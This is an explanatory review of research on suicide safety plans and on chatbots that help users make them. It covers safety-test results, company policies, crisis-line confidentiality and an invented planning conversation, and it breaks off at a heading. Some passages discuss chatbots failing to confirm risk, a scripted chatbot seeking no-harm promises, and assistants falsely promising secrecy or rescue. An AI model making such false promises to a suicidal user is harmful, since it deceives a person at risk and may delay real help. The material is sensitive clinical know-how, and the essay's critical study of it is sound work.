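The 43% figure looks less secure because much of the data behind it came from nonrandomised studies. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* that the meta-analysis drew partly on two nonrandomised studies with more than 1,000 patients each, the veterans' study and the first ED-SAFE study. Together, these two supplied more than half of the participants.

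It also drew on two well-powered randomised trials, but neither tested Stanley and Brown's plan. One, in Taiwan, tested crisis postcards sent to people who were also receiving case management. The other tested the Attempted Suicide Short Intervention Program (ASSIP), a three-session therapy that includes crisis planning.

Later research has weakened the case for both. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) classifies the postcard trial as ineffective. It classifies the original ASSIP trial as effective and two later trials of the therapy as ineffective, and gives no verdict on a third. Pooling the four ASSIP trials gives an odds ratio for further attempts of 0.96, with an interval from 0.28 to 3.32. The interval is too wide to show whether the therapy works, but the pooled result makes the original trial much less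 persuasive.

Homan and colleagues' overall result is more encouraging. They found 36 randomised trials of brief help for adults who had attempted suicide. In the 23 that could be used to estimate the effect on further attempts, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with help than without it (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). But the trials covered everything from psychotherapy to postcards. Only one tested a safety plan by name, and it was a feasibility study that also included phone calls. The review excluded studies of people who had suicidal thoughts but had not made an attempt, which removes much of the research on safety plans.

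Estimates for different kinds of help were less certain. For brief psychotherapeutic interventions, the category that included the one safety plan trial, the odds ratio was 0.75, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.14. When Homan and colleagues used a method meant to correct for unpublished trials, the overall effect weakened to an odds ratio of 0.84 (0.61 to 1.15). They caution that the method is unreliable when trials differ as much as these did. Even the uncorrected overall result is stronger evidence for brief help after an attempt in general than for safety plans.

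Results for the military are less favourable than the Fort Carson trial might suggest. Bayliss and colleagues' *Are Suicide Prevention Interventions Effective for Current and Ex‐Serving Military Personnel* (2026) reviewed 24 studies, including 17 randomised trials, and found no significant overall effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Psychiatric News' *Suicidality Interventions Show Little Efficacy Among Military Personnel* notes that the interventions included crisis response planning, motivational interviewing and magnetic stimulation of the brain. An average across such different treatments can hide one that works, but the review still makes it unwise to treat a single trial with eight attempts as settled evidence for soldiers.

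### Children and adolescents

Albaum and colleagues found ten studies of safety planning with young people, covering 1,002 participants, and could combine the results of five. Plans made no clear difference to suicide attempts (relative risk 1.03, confidence interval 0.12 to 8.88). The interval is so wide that the data are compatible with plans preventing almost nine in ten attempts or making attempts almost nine times as common. Plans also made no clear difference to return visits to hospital (relative risk 0.99, confidence interval 0.29 to 3.35).

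The effect on suicidal thoughts was tiny. Albaum and colleagues call it non-significant, but their reported interval, 0.01 to 0.21 standard deviations, narrowly excludes zero.

The review concludes that the evidence on whether safety plans reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour in adolescents is small and limited. Elsewhere it says the results suggest that the plans do not reduce them, which overstates the findings. Five of the ten studies were pilots, and several comparison groups received parts of a safety plan as ordinary care, which would hide any benefit. The two adequately sized trials that properly randomised young people found no significant difference, but a small benefit remains possible.

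A safety plan might work less well for a teenager than for an adult. Albaum and colleagues note that conflict with other people more often triggers adolescents' suicide attempts, while money and illness play a larger part for adults. If a 15-year-old's plan is to go to their mother, it is not much use on an evening when they have had a terrible argument with her. Most of the studies involved parents in some way, but none formally tested whether that helped. AI developers should not assume that the adult results apply to teenage users.

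### Separating the plan from everything around it

Quinlivan, Westhead and colleagues (2025) examined 23 earlier reviews in *Psychosocial interventions for self-harm and suicide prevention in liaison psychiatry*. They found that brief, person-centred help was the approach most consistently linked to fewer suicide attempts, particularly when it combined safety planning with follow-up. None of the reviews provided high-certainty evidence, and some of those on brief interventions drew heavily on the same studies, so agreement among them may be much weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviews.

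The main difficulty in interpreting this research is that people who received a plan usually received other things too.

| Study | Random assignment | What the plan group received | What the comparison group received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues | Yes | Plan, supportive session | Question about safety, supportive session |
| Stanley and colleagues | No | Plan, weekly calls | Usual care |
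| First ED-SAFE study | No | Screening, self-completed plan, calls | Usual care |
| ED-SAFE 2 | Yes, by department | Jointly written plan, changes to staff training and workflow | Earlier care with universal screening |
| Weinstock and colleagues | Yes | Plan, calls from the same clinician, monitoring | Monitoring and emergency referral |

Only the trial by Bryan and colleagues comes close to isolating the plan's effect, and it was very small. A hospital can conclude from the larger studies that offering a plan with follow-up calls is probably worthwhile. If it can offer both, it doesn't urgently need to know which part works, but the question matters much more to anyone who wants to offer the plan without the calls.

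Limited evidence suggests that follow-up may account for some of the benefit of safety plans. Albaum and colleagues describe a study of 142 adolescents in hospital who all made safety plans and then received either one follow-up call or six. More calls in the week after discharge may have been linked to better outcomes, but the study was not fully randomised. In the military review, care management, follow-up or monitoring also appeared more effective against suicide attempts than behavioural interventions, although the researchers urge caution because the studies were few and the risk of bias was high.

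The effect of a plan is harder to separate from the effect of human attention than from the effect of phone calls. The conversation that produces the plan might help someone who feels that nobody cares whether they live. In the Fort Carson trial, both groups had a therapist's support, but writing a plan takes much longer than the few seconds needed to ask the contract question. One of the later ASSIP trials used a tougher comparison, because the other group received crisis counselling. Homan and colleagues classify the therapy as ineffective in that trial, which is what one would expect if much of the benefit came from talking to somebody, but also if the therapy did nothing.

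The newest trials will help show what follow-up adds, but not whether the safety plan itself works. In *Comparative effectiveness of safety planning intervention with instrumental support calls*, Radin, Shaw and colleagues describe a trial that gives everyone a safety plan and then compares support calls with caring text messages. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists 1,520 participants for this trial under the title *Suicide Prevention Among Recipients of Care*, but the researchers do not appear to have published results yet. *Safe Treatment for Emergency Presentation for Suicidal Ideation and Behavior in Youth*, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists as still enrolling, gives people aged 13 to 24 a session in the emergency department, with or without follow-up contacts. In the pilot trial *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults*, every participant wrote a plan with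 a clinician before randomisation.

Researchers have good reason to design trials this way, since safety plans are now recommended care in many places and few clinicians would want to withhold one from a suicidal patient. But a trial could separate the plan's effect from that of the attention by giving one group a planning session and the other an equally long supportive conversation, with the same emergency help and follow-up for both. If the plan alone produced the benefit that the 2021 meta-analysis implies, a trial with about 400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the jail trial was not much smaller than that.

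Until a trial tests the plan alone, nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain if a person wrote it without a clinician in the room or a call the following week. An AI assistant that helps a user write a safety plan offers the part of the package whose separate effect is least certain.

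## Making a safety plan with a chatbot

A user can go through every question on the safety plan form with a language model at night, when clinics are closed. The trials don't show whether a plan made this way would help, and the closest evidence comes from research on what the clinician contributes.

### What the clinician adds

Lohani led the most direct test, with 82 adults who answered online advertisements, 66 of whom finished. All 82 had thought about suicide in the past week or had a history of suicidal behaviour. Each had a video session with a clinician. The researchers texted participants three times a day for two weeks before the session and two weeks after it to ask how strong their suicidal thoughts had been.

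The sessions differed in two ways. In some, the clinician asked the fixed questions on the Columbia scale, while in others the participant told the story of their latest crisis and the clinician prompted them to go on. Then some participants filled in Stanley and Brown's form on their own, and others wrote a crisis response plan on a card with the clinician. The table gives the paper's effect sizes for the fall in suicidal thoughts.

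| | Fixed questions first | Story of the crisis first |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in the form alone | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Wrote the card with the clinician | 0.12 | 0.19 |

These figures match the differences between the before and after averages on a logarithmic scale. If that is what they are, suicidal thoughts fell by about 23% in the group that improved most and 9% in the group that improved least.

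People who told their story improved more, whichever plan they made. Writing the plan with a clinician rather than alone made no clear difference, and the people who improved most told their story and then filled in the form alone. This finding may not apply to chatbots, because a clinician had explained the form to these people, stayed to answer questions and checked the result. Every group made a plan with some help from a clinician, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from planning.

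The differences are also less certain than the paper's tiny p-values suggest. The statistical model let participants start at different levels but assumed that everyone in a group changed by the same proportion. With dozens of surveys from each person, that assumption greatly overstates how much evidence 66 people provide. The trial did not measure attempts, and its follow-up lasted only two weeks.

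Lohani suggests that telling the story helps people recognise their own warning signs. If that is right, a chatbot has an advantage over a paper form, because it can ask "What happened next?" as a clinician would. But the clinicians also offered support and validation while they listened. If the benefit came from having another person hear the story, a chatbot might not reproduce it.

### Studies of language models and plans

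No published trial appears to have measured suicide attempts after people at risk made a safety plan with a language model. Two studies address different but related questions.

Donnelly, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings*, tested whether models could judge the quality of existing safety plans. Trained coders scored each answer in 266 plans from 61 New York State clinics on a scale of 0 (nothing usable) to 3 (highly specific). Three models then scored the same answers.

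The researchers measured agreement with a weighted F1-score, which runs from 0 to 100. On the four-point scale, the best results ranged from 52 for warning signs to 80 for reasons for living. Merging two of the four scores raised the range to 77–92. Some of that improvement came from making the task easier. For reasons for living, about 85% of answers had the same score after the merger, so a rater who gave every answer that score would have had an F1-score of about 78.

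The coders' own scores may be more useful to anyone designing a planning conversation. On means safety, 65% of answers scored 0 or 1, and only 10% got the top score. Clinicians in ordinary clinics evidently find this step hard to complete well, and a model that imitated their plans would have the same weakness. An assistant could use automatic scoring to notice that "make the house safe" is too vague and ask who will do what. However, the scorer could not check whether the plan names a suitable person, because Donnelly and colleagues left out the steps about other people after anonymisation had removed too many of the names. Even a highly specific plan may also go unused.

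*Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-help chatbot built by giving GPT-4 a script. The chatbot calms the user, builds trust, explores the cause of the crisis and looks for solutions. In the last stage, "Obtain Direct Commitment", it tries to get the user to commit to following the agreed steps, seeking help if suicidal thoughts return, and temporarily refraining from self-harm. The first two are commitments to act, but the third is a no-harm promise, and the paper cites no research on no-harm contracts.

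The paper's evaluation could not show whether asking for a promise not to self-harm was wise, because nobody at risk took part, for understandable ethical reasons. Instead, twenty psychology professionals played the user and then rated the chatbot, with average ratings between 5.93 and 6.33 out of 7. (Twenty whole-number ratings cannot average 5.93 or 6.33. All the averages fit 15 raters, so some answers may be missing.) A professional playing a part loses nothing by making the promise and has no relapse to hide afterwards. The paper still concludes that the chatbot can provide effective therapeutic intervention to people with suicidal ideation.

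A trial of safety planning with an assistant should compare a crisis number alone with a crisis number plus a plan, because many users would otherwise get only the number. It would not need to show that the assistant is as good as a clinician. If 5% of users would attempt suicide within six months and planning cut that by a quarter, researchers would need about 4,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. The large assistants have enough users, but tracking what happens to them would be harder, because repeatedly checking on participants gives them follow-up contact that may itself help.

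### What the safety tests score

Most evaluations of how chatbots respond to suicidal users test whether they notice danger and direct the user to help. One of the most developed is VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health. One model simulates a distressed user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model judges the conversation. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 100 simulated users and up to 35 questions for the judge. The questions cover whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it, guides the user to human care, talks supportively, and stays within the limits of an AI.

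To check the scoring in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six of the company's experienced clinicians use the same scoring guide to rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a model judge's agreement with their consensus was slightly higher, at 0.81. When two clinicians disagreed, most often one saw best practice and the other saw a high potential for harm.

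By far the most common serious fault was failing to confirm whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe, which clinicians recorded in 53% of ratings. In 15%, the chatbot had not given a specific 24-hour crisis service. Clinicians recorded a failure to encourage a user in immediate danger to be with another person in 3.3% of ratings, and a failure to encourage the user to find a safe place or keep away from means of harm in 3%. These last two figures are shares of all ratings, but clinicians judged the danger imminent in fewer than one rating in five, so the failure rate among users in imminent danger must have been several times higher.

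*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* acknowledges that none of the simulated users was under 18 and that nobody knows whether the results carry over to real conversations. The clinicians found the way the simulated users communicated only somewhat realistic. Newer models have also come out since the tests, so the failure rates are more useful for deciding what to check in current assistants than for estimating how those assistants behave.

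VERA-MH's published rubric does not mention safety plans, no-harm promises or secrecy. It rewards several ingredients of a plan, including coping strategies, contact with other people and help with whatever stops the user seeking care, but gives no extra credit for combining them into something the user can keep. A chatbot could also ask for a no-harm promise without clearly breaking a rule. The closest item penalizes questions that steer the user towards denying suicidal thoughts, such as "You're not going to do anything, are you?" Belli and colleagues score each conversation separately and look only at its text, so their test can't show whether an assistant remembers the plan the next day or whether the app lets the user save it.

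In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues collected 2,046 messages about mental health from real datasets instead of using simulated users. They had a model rate five other models' replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), after checking model ratings against those of human experts. Two models, gpt-5-nano and deepseek-v3.2-exp, seldom gave harmful replies, while the other three did so much more often. All five handled indirect signs of danger poorly and relied on formulaic answers. Such answers would be a particular handicap in safety planning, which depends on the user's own details. But a test of replies to single messages can't show whether a model would manage a whole planning conversation.

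*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real use, and it comes from the company that makes the chatbot it examined. It audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. A model flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, and psychologists reviewed the rest. They found real risk in 80, and Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

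Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. Excluding the conversations in which the psychologists found no risk raises the rate to about 0.56%, which is still low. They rightly call their figure a lower bound, because the psychologists never saw any dangerous conversations that the first model missed.

In one of the three exceptions, Ash encouraged the user to contact a person and obtained a commitment to do so, but did not give a hotline number. The audit therefore counted the conversation as a failure despite the next-step agreement. It would have counted it as a success if Ash had shown the number, even if the user had ignored it. Ash should have both obtained the commitment and given the number. The audit did not follow up on the outcomes of either response, so developers can't use it to determine which one helped.

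### What the rules require

Company policies differ mainly in what happens after the crisis number appears. Saltz and Leibowicz compared them as of February 2026. Google's policy had Gemini respond to high-risk prompts by redirecting the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Anthropic used a classifier to trigger a crisis banner. OpenAI combined referral with empathy and grounding exercises, which draw the person's attention back to their surroundings. Meta supplied safety tools for its Llama models but let developers decide whether to turn them on.

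Each large developer also publishes general principles for its models. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec call for a supportive reply that encourages real-world help, with crisis resources when danger seems imminent. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, requires Claude to point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has restricted it to other subjects. Both documents are compatible with making a safety plan, but neither requires one.

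The same is true of California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for suicidal ideation that includes referring the user to a crisis service such as a hotline. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. An operator could meet the referral requirement by showing a banner at the right moment, and the annual count would then include each time the banner appeared, whether or not the user called.

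Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan, and that ending the conversation after showing a number may not be adequate support. They are right, but that doesn't mean the law should require chatbots to make safety plans. Regulators can easily check whether a chatbot gave a referral, and nobody has yet shown that a plan made with a chatbot prevents suicide attempts. A sensible rule for now would require chatbots to give the referral and allow them to help make a plan.

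Assistants can also make a referral easier to use. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents in which a "warm handoff", where a provider personally connects the patient to the next service, worked better than an electronic referral. An assistant usually can't make that connection, but it can ask why the user is reluctant to call and help them write the first sentence they will say or text.

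### A planning conversation

Neil is an invented user, a 41-year-old joiner in Leeds who moved into a rented flat after his marriage ended. At twenty to midnight he writes to an assistant, "I don't want to be here any more."

The assistant starts with the present danger, because a plan for next Sunday won't help someone who may not survive tonight. It asks, "Do you mean you're thinking about killing yourself?" Neil says yes. It asks whether he has already done anything to hurt himself and whether he thinks he might act on the thoughts tonight. He says he hasn't hurt himself and probably won't act tonight, but he has been thinking about suicide since Sunday. The assistant gives him the number for Samaritans, 116 123, which he can call at any hour in Britain. The American crisis line, 988, wouldn't help him, so an assistant that doesn't know where the user is should ask.

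It then turns to means safety: "Is there anything nearby that you've thought of using? You don't have to tell me what it is." Neil says there is. The assistant doesn't need to know more, and naming possibilities could suggest new ones to him. If he named the method himself, the assistant would still talk only about keeping distance between him and it. In the United States, there is good reason to make one exception and ask whether there is a gun in the home. Clinicians there routinely ask about firearms, and an assistant can do so without discussing a gun's use.

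"Who could come and take it away for a while, so that you don't have to handle it?" Neil mentions Gaz, a friend who lives ten minutes away. They write a message together: "Can you come round tonight? I'm not doing great and there's something I need you to look after." Neil sends it and goes to wait in the shared kitchen downstairs. They agree that he will ring Samaritans if Gaz hasn't answered in fifteen minutes.

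Gaz replies that he is on his way, so there is now time to plan. The assistant first asks Neil what was happening on Sunday, just before it got bad. Neil says he had dropped his children at their mother's and then sat in the van outside his flat for an hour because he couldn't face going in. When the assistant asks what happened next, he says he went up, drank, and looked through old photographs. Later he went down to the workshop and planed a door, and felt a little better.

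The assistant can now propose "Sat in the van, can't go in" as the first line, in his own words. It should not reword this as "loneliness after contact with the children". Stamatis and colleagues describe a user with a private colour code, in which black meant thinking intensely about self-harm or suicide and red meant being about to act. For that user, "black" would be a better warning sign than any textbook phrase, and better than "red", which comes too late to start a plan.

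The assistant asks Neil whether the workshop, which seems an obvious coping step, is a safe place for him to be when he feels like this. Neil thinks about it and says not really. He chooses instead to walk to the late shop with a football podcast on. He can message his five-a-side group for company without explaining why, and he names Gaz and his sister Ruth as people he could ask for help. The assistant asks whether telling either of them could make things worse. Neil says Ruth would worry, but she would pick up.

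Next it tests the plan: "It's Sunday and you're in the van. How likely are you to walk to the shop instead of going up?" Neil says fifty-fifty, less if it's raining. The assistant doesn't ask him to commit harder. It asks what he could do in the rain, and he says he could ring Ruth from the driver's seat. By the end, the plan reads:

- Sat in the van, can't go in: that's the sign.
- Walk to the late shop, podcast on. If it's raining, ring Ruth from the van.
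- Message the five-a-side lot about anything.
- Tell Gaz or Ruth it's bad. They both know.
- Samaritans, 116 123, any time. Doctor's surgery from eight.
- Gaz is keeping what I gave him until we both think it's fine.
- If I might do something now: 999 or A&E, skip the rest, don't stay on my own.

"They both know" isn't true yet, so the assistant suggests sending Ruth a copy in the morning and asks whether Neil is all right with that. A copy also helps because a plan that exists only in the chat depends on a charged phone, a working account and the patience to scroll back through a painful conversation. Neil writes the plan out by hand and decides to keep it behind the sun visor of the van, where he is likely to be when he needs it.

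Before they finish, the assistant asks Neil whether Gaz has arrived and whether his suicidal thoughts are stronger or weaker than at the start. If Neil had grown tired halfway through, the assistant could have settled for the warning sign, one thing to do and one person to call.

### When emergency help comes first

The assistant should stop working on the plan at once if the user has already hurt themselves or taken something, has the means in hand and intends to use them, can't say that they will be safe for the next few minutes, or is too intoxicated or confused to follow the planning. A user who says they have taken something but feel fine still needs emergency help, because feeling fine doesn't show that they are out of danger.

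The assistant's messages should then become very short. It should ask the user to call emergency services now, to move away from anything they might use to hurt themselves, and to get to another person, even a neighbour they hardly know. It should put one request in each message, because someone in that state may act on the first line without reading the rest. It should say that it can't make the call itself. If the user stops replying, the assistant can't tell whether they are on the phone or in worse danger, which is a good reason to give the emergency number in the first message.

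Some users refuse to call emergency services because they fear the police or an involuntary hospital stay. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines for this reason, and that police involvement can be dangerous for some minority groups. The assistant shouldn't promise that the police won't come or that the user won't be hospitalized against their will. It can ask what the user fears most and look for a way to get help that they can accept, such as having a friend drive them to an emergency department. If the user has already been injured or poisoned, the assistant should keep urging them to call emergency services while they look for someone to drive them.

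Harder cases fall between these and Neil's. A user may plan to attempt suicide on Friday but have no intention of acting tonight. There is time for the assistant to help them make a safety plan, but its first step needs to be contacting a professional or a crisis service tomorrow morning. The assistant should also ask the user to put the means of suicide out of reach tonight, since they could act before Friday.

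### When the user names nobody

A user who says "There isn't anyone" may mean it literally, or may mean that there is nobody they could bear to tell. The assistant shouldn't argue, because saying "surely there's someone" could prompt the user to prove that there isn't. It can ask for less instead, such as "Is there anyone you wouldn't mind sitting near, even if you never told them about this?" The third step of the safety plan requires only company, so a library, a regular bus driver or the man at the late shop can be enough.

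The next step does involve telling someone, and the user can list a crisis line first. The assistant can help the user prepare for the call by drafting an opening such as "I don't have anyone to talk to and I'm having thoughts of suicide." The plan can leave a blank line for contacts the user might add later, such as a doctor, a support group or a former colleague, because a blank is more honest than the name of someone the user will never call.

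Means safety is hardest for someone who is alone, because the usual advice is to have another person take the means away. A crisis-line counsellor can help the user work out a safe arrangement. Until that is in place, the user can spend the night somewhere else or at least go where other people are.

The assistant will tend to put itself on the blank line for a person who can help, and the user may suggest it too. The plan can include talking to the assistant among the things the user does alone, like the podcast and the walk. But if the assistant is listed in place of a person, the plan will look complete even though it includes nobody who can come to the user's door.

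## Promises of secrecy

An assistant that agrees to keep a user's secret may become the only one who knows about the danger. The invented conversation at the start began with "Promise you won't tell anyone." Refusing such a request badly is also dangerous, because the user may close the chat, leaving nobody who knows they are at risk.

### What the user is asking for

A secrecy promise is an assurance that what the user says will not reach anyone else. It is easy to confuse with privacy, which concerns who can read the chat. Privacy depends on what the company stores, which settings the user has chosen, and who else uses the user's phone. An assistant can describe these factors but can't change most of them.

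Confidentiality is a professional's duty to protect what a client tells them, with exceptions that the professional can explain beforehand. A psychologist who breaches it may have to answer to a licensing board. Discretion is a less formal, everyday virtue. A discreet friend won't tell others at dinner about your bad night, but she would call your sister if she thought you were about to die. An ordinary assistant can offer a little discretion, since it won't contact a user's family on its own initiative. But if it remembers earlier chats and the user shares the account with a partner, the subject could come up in front of the partner.

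A user who asks for secrecy often wants something narrower, such as keeping the police away or keeping one particular person from finding out. In Psychiatric Times, Whiteside says that people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear judgment, being treated differently, or losing control of their choices. An assistant can't promise complete secrecy, but it can often address the particular fear if it asks, "Who are you most worried would find out?"

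### How therapists and first-aiders answer

Therapists try to explain the limits of confidentiality before a client asks for secrecy. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, as reproduced by SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, calls protecting confidential information a "primary obligation" but recognises that law and institutional rules may limit it. Psychologists are also expected to discuss those limits, normally at the start of treatment, so a client who later mentions suicide already knows roughly what the therapist might do.

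Suicide prevention courses teach friends and colleagues not to promise secrecy. Mental Health First Aid International's *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviours* (2021), which advises members of the public, says never to agree to keep a suicide plan or a risk of suicide secret. It suggests explaining the refusal by saying something like "I care about you too much to keep a secret like this." The helper should involve the person in deciding who else will know. If the person refuses permission, the helper may have to tell someone anyway, and should then let the person know who will be told. NYC 988's *If Someone You Know is Thinking About Suicide* also warns, "Don't be sworn to secrecy", and Mental Health First Aid Australia (2025) repeats the rule.

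The rule comes from expert opinion because a trial that randomly assigned friends to keep or break a suicidal person's confidence would be unethical. In *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour* (Ross, Kelly and Jorm, 2014), 41 professionals and 35 people who had been suicidal rated possible pieces of advice. The two panels' ratings of the 12 statements on confidentiality were almost perfectly correlated (0.98).

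*Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* (Jorm, Ross and Colucci, 2018) compared eight expert panels, including ones from India, Japan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. All eight endorsed involving the suicidal person in decisions about who else knows. The rule against secrecy is not among the 18 statements that every panel endorsed, perhaps only because the panels did not all rate the same list.

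An assistant can follow only part of this advice. It can decline to promise secrecy and help the user choose whom to tell. But if it says "I can't keep this secret", it implies that it is about to tell someone, as a friend could, and it usually has no way to do so.

### What crisis lines do without consent

In the United States, the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone about suicide. If someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor must first try to get them to take part in their own safety, using the least invasive option that will work. The counsellor may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, and must do so if the person is still unwilling or unable to act or has already begun an attempt.

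988 Lifeline's supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, defines imminent risk as a belief that the person will probably kill or seriously harm themselves very soon unless somebody acts. After every emergency dispatch, staff and a supervisor review whether a more collaborative approach could have worked. For instance, having a friend drive the person to hospital would be less invasive than sending a police car.

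However, the policy does not require counsellors to tell callers at the outset that help may be sent without their consent. Trans Lifeline's *Safe Hotlines for Crisis Callers* objects that most callers to crisis lines are never clearly told this. The objection is fair even if the interventions are justified, because callers can't weigh a risk they don't know about.

988 Lifeline tells the public that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, and that over half of those dispatches have the caller's consent. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper for Vibrant Emotional Health, the organisation that runs the line, gives more detailed figures. The table combines the figures for the two groups of centres that reported to Vibrant.

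| Reporting centres, June 2019 to September 2023 | Calls |
|---|---|
| Answered | 3,123,901 |
| Judged to involve imminent risk | 104,133 |
| Emergency services sent with consent | 26,904 |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 23,683 |
| Emergency services sent, person not found | 7,629 |

Counsellors sent help without consent in about one call in 130, but in nearly one in four of the calls judged to involve imminent risk. The second figure is the relevant one for someone about to describe a plan for tonight. Of all dispatches, 46% were consensual. The claim that over half are consensual leaves out the people whom emergency services could not find.

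Drapeau warns that centres record these cases differently, and centres have also differed in how often they send emergency services. In a 2007 sample, one centre sent them on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%, and a caller could not have known which kind of centre would answer.

Several British services set the threshold for breaking confidentiality differently. Samaritans describes itself as confidential "in most situations and for most people", with safeguarding exceptions, and doesn't require a name. CALM's *Helpline confidentiality policy* allows staff to act without consent when someone is carrying out a suicide plan, but only if the person has already disclosed the information emergency services would need. Self Injury Support's *Safeguarding and Confidentiality* is similar, and its listening service won't ask callers who or where they are. The Listening Place, which offers regular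 support from volunteers, promises to share information only with a visitor's express permission.

Callers to CALM can keep some control by not saying where they are, but chatbot users usually can't, because the company may already have their email address, payment details and approximate location.

### What honesty about limits costs

Those who explain the limits of confidentiality worry that people will tell them less. Ford and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, tested this with 562 students at three Californian high schools. Each student heard a randomly assigned recording of a visit to a doctor, who promised unconditional confidentiality, promised confidentiality with limits, or didn't mention it.

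Among students who heard a doctor promise secrecy, either unconditionally or with limits, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. After the unconditional promise, 72% were willing to return to that doctor, compared with 62% after the promise with limits.

Fifty-three percent of the students whose doctor said nothing about confidentiality said they would return. Stating the limits may therefore have been better than avoiding the subject, but a simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance. The doctor students were most willing to return to had also made a promise that a real doctor could not keep. The students answered right after the recording, so the trial couldn't measure what happens when a patient finds out that the promise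 was false. The trial also concerned ordinary health care, and a suicidal teenager might react much more strongly to hearing about exceptions.

*Confidentiality in health care* (1993) surveyed 1,295 teenage students in Massachusetts and found that 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents.

Later research points to fear of what the listener will do. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which some expected even for mild suicidal thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced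 or under their control.

Those clients had all concealed something, so the study can't show how common concealment is, but it suggests that vague warnings are the worst kind. A client who hears "I may need to take steps to keep you safe" can imagine a locked ward. Hearing exactly what would lead to hospital may help them realise that the thoughts they had last week would not put them there.

Trans Lifeline, a hotline run by and for trans people, goes further in *The Problem With 988* (2024) and calls for an end to all interventions without consent. The group says these interventions cause trauma, particularly to trans people, people of colour and minors, and that dozens are fatal every year. 988 Lifeline itself accepts that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous for some people. But a count of deaths during interventions can't show whether ending them would save lives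 without a count of the deaths they prevent.

Crisis lines have a history of doing too little. Mishara and colleagues listened in on calls to American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. According to Drapeau, centres sent emergency services in only six of them. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellors did not start any rescue. In response, the network wrote its rules on imminent risk.

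I think users will probably disclose somewhat less if an assistant is honest about the limits of secrecy, but it should be honest anyway. A false promise might lead a user to say more in the moment, but a user who discovers the lie may never tell anyone again, including a person who could have helped. To reduce how much users hold back, the assistant can be specific about the limits and make clear in the same message that the user can still talk to it.

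### Why an assistant can promise neither silence nor rescue

An assistant that says "I won't tell anyone" doesn't control what happens to the chat. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that, for adults who have chosen someone for ChatGPT to alert, automated systems look for serious suicide risk and trained staff may then review the conversation. ChatGPT tells the user when this happens, but by then the user has written what the systems flagged.

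Other companies also allow some human access. In 2025 Google warned Gemini users that human reviewers read some chats, and advised them not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Anthropic's policy that year barred staff from reading Claude conversations unless the user consented or the company was enforcing its usage rules. The privacy policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Character.AI all permit the company to disclose user data when the law requires it.

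The company may not even be free to delete a user's chats. In May 2025 a federal court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered users who had deleted conversations they regretted, although it had nothing to do with mental health. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

Whether a company will call the police can depend on the user's age and the type of threat. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it might refer imminent threats against other people to law enforcement, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. An assistant that told every suicidal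 user "nobody will call the police" could therefore be wrong when the user was under 18.

Rescue is also uncertain, even when staff can read chats. The Pulitzer Center reported that OpenAI's review team can't keep up, but a user who learns that staff have access may conclude that someone is reading this chat and will send help. An assistant that hints at a rescue, or falsely claims to have handed the chat to a person, may persuade the user to wait instead of calling for help.

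These policies also change faster than models do. A model may have learned last year's policy, so unless the developer gives it the current one, it should tell users only the parts least likely to change, which are that the company stores chats and that people may sometimes read them.

### When the assistant encourages the secret

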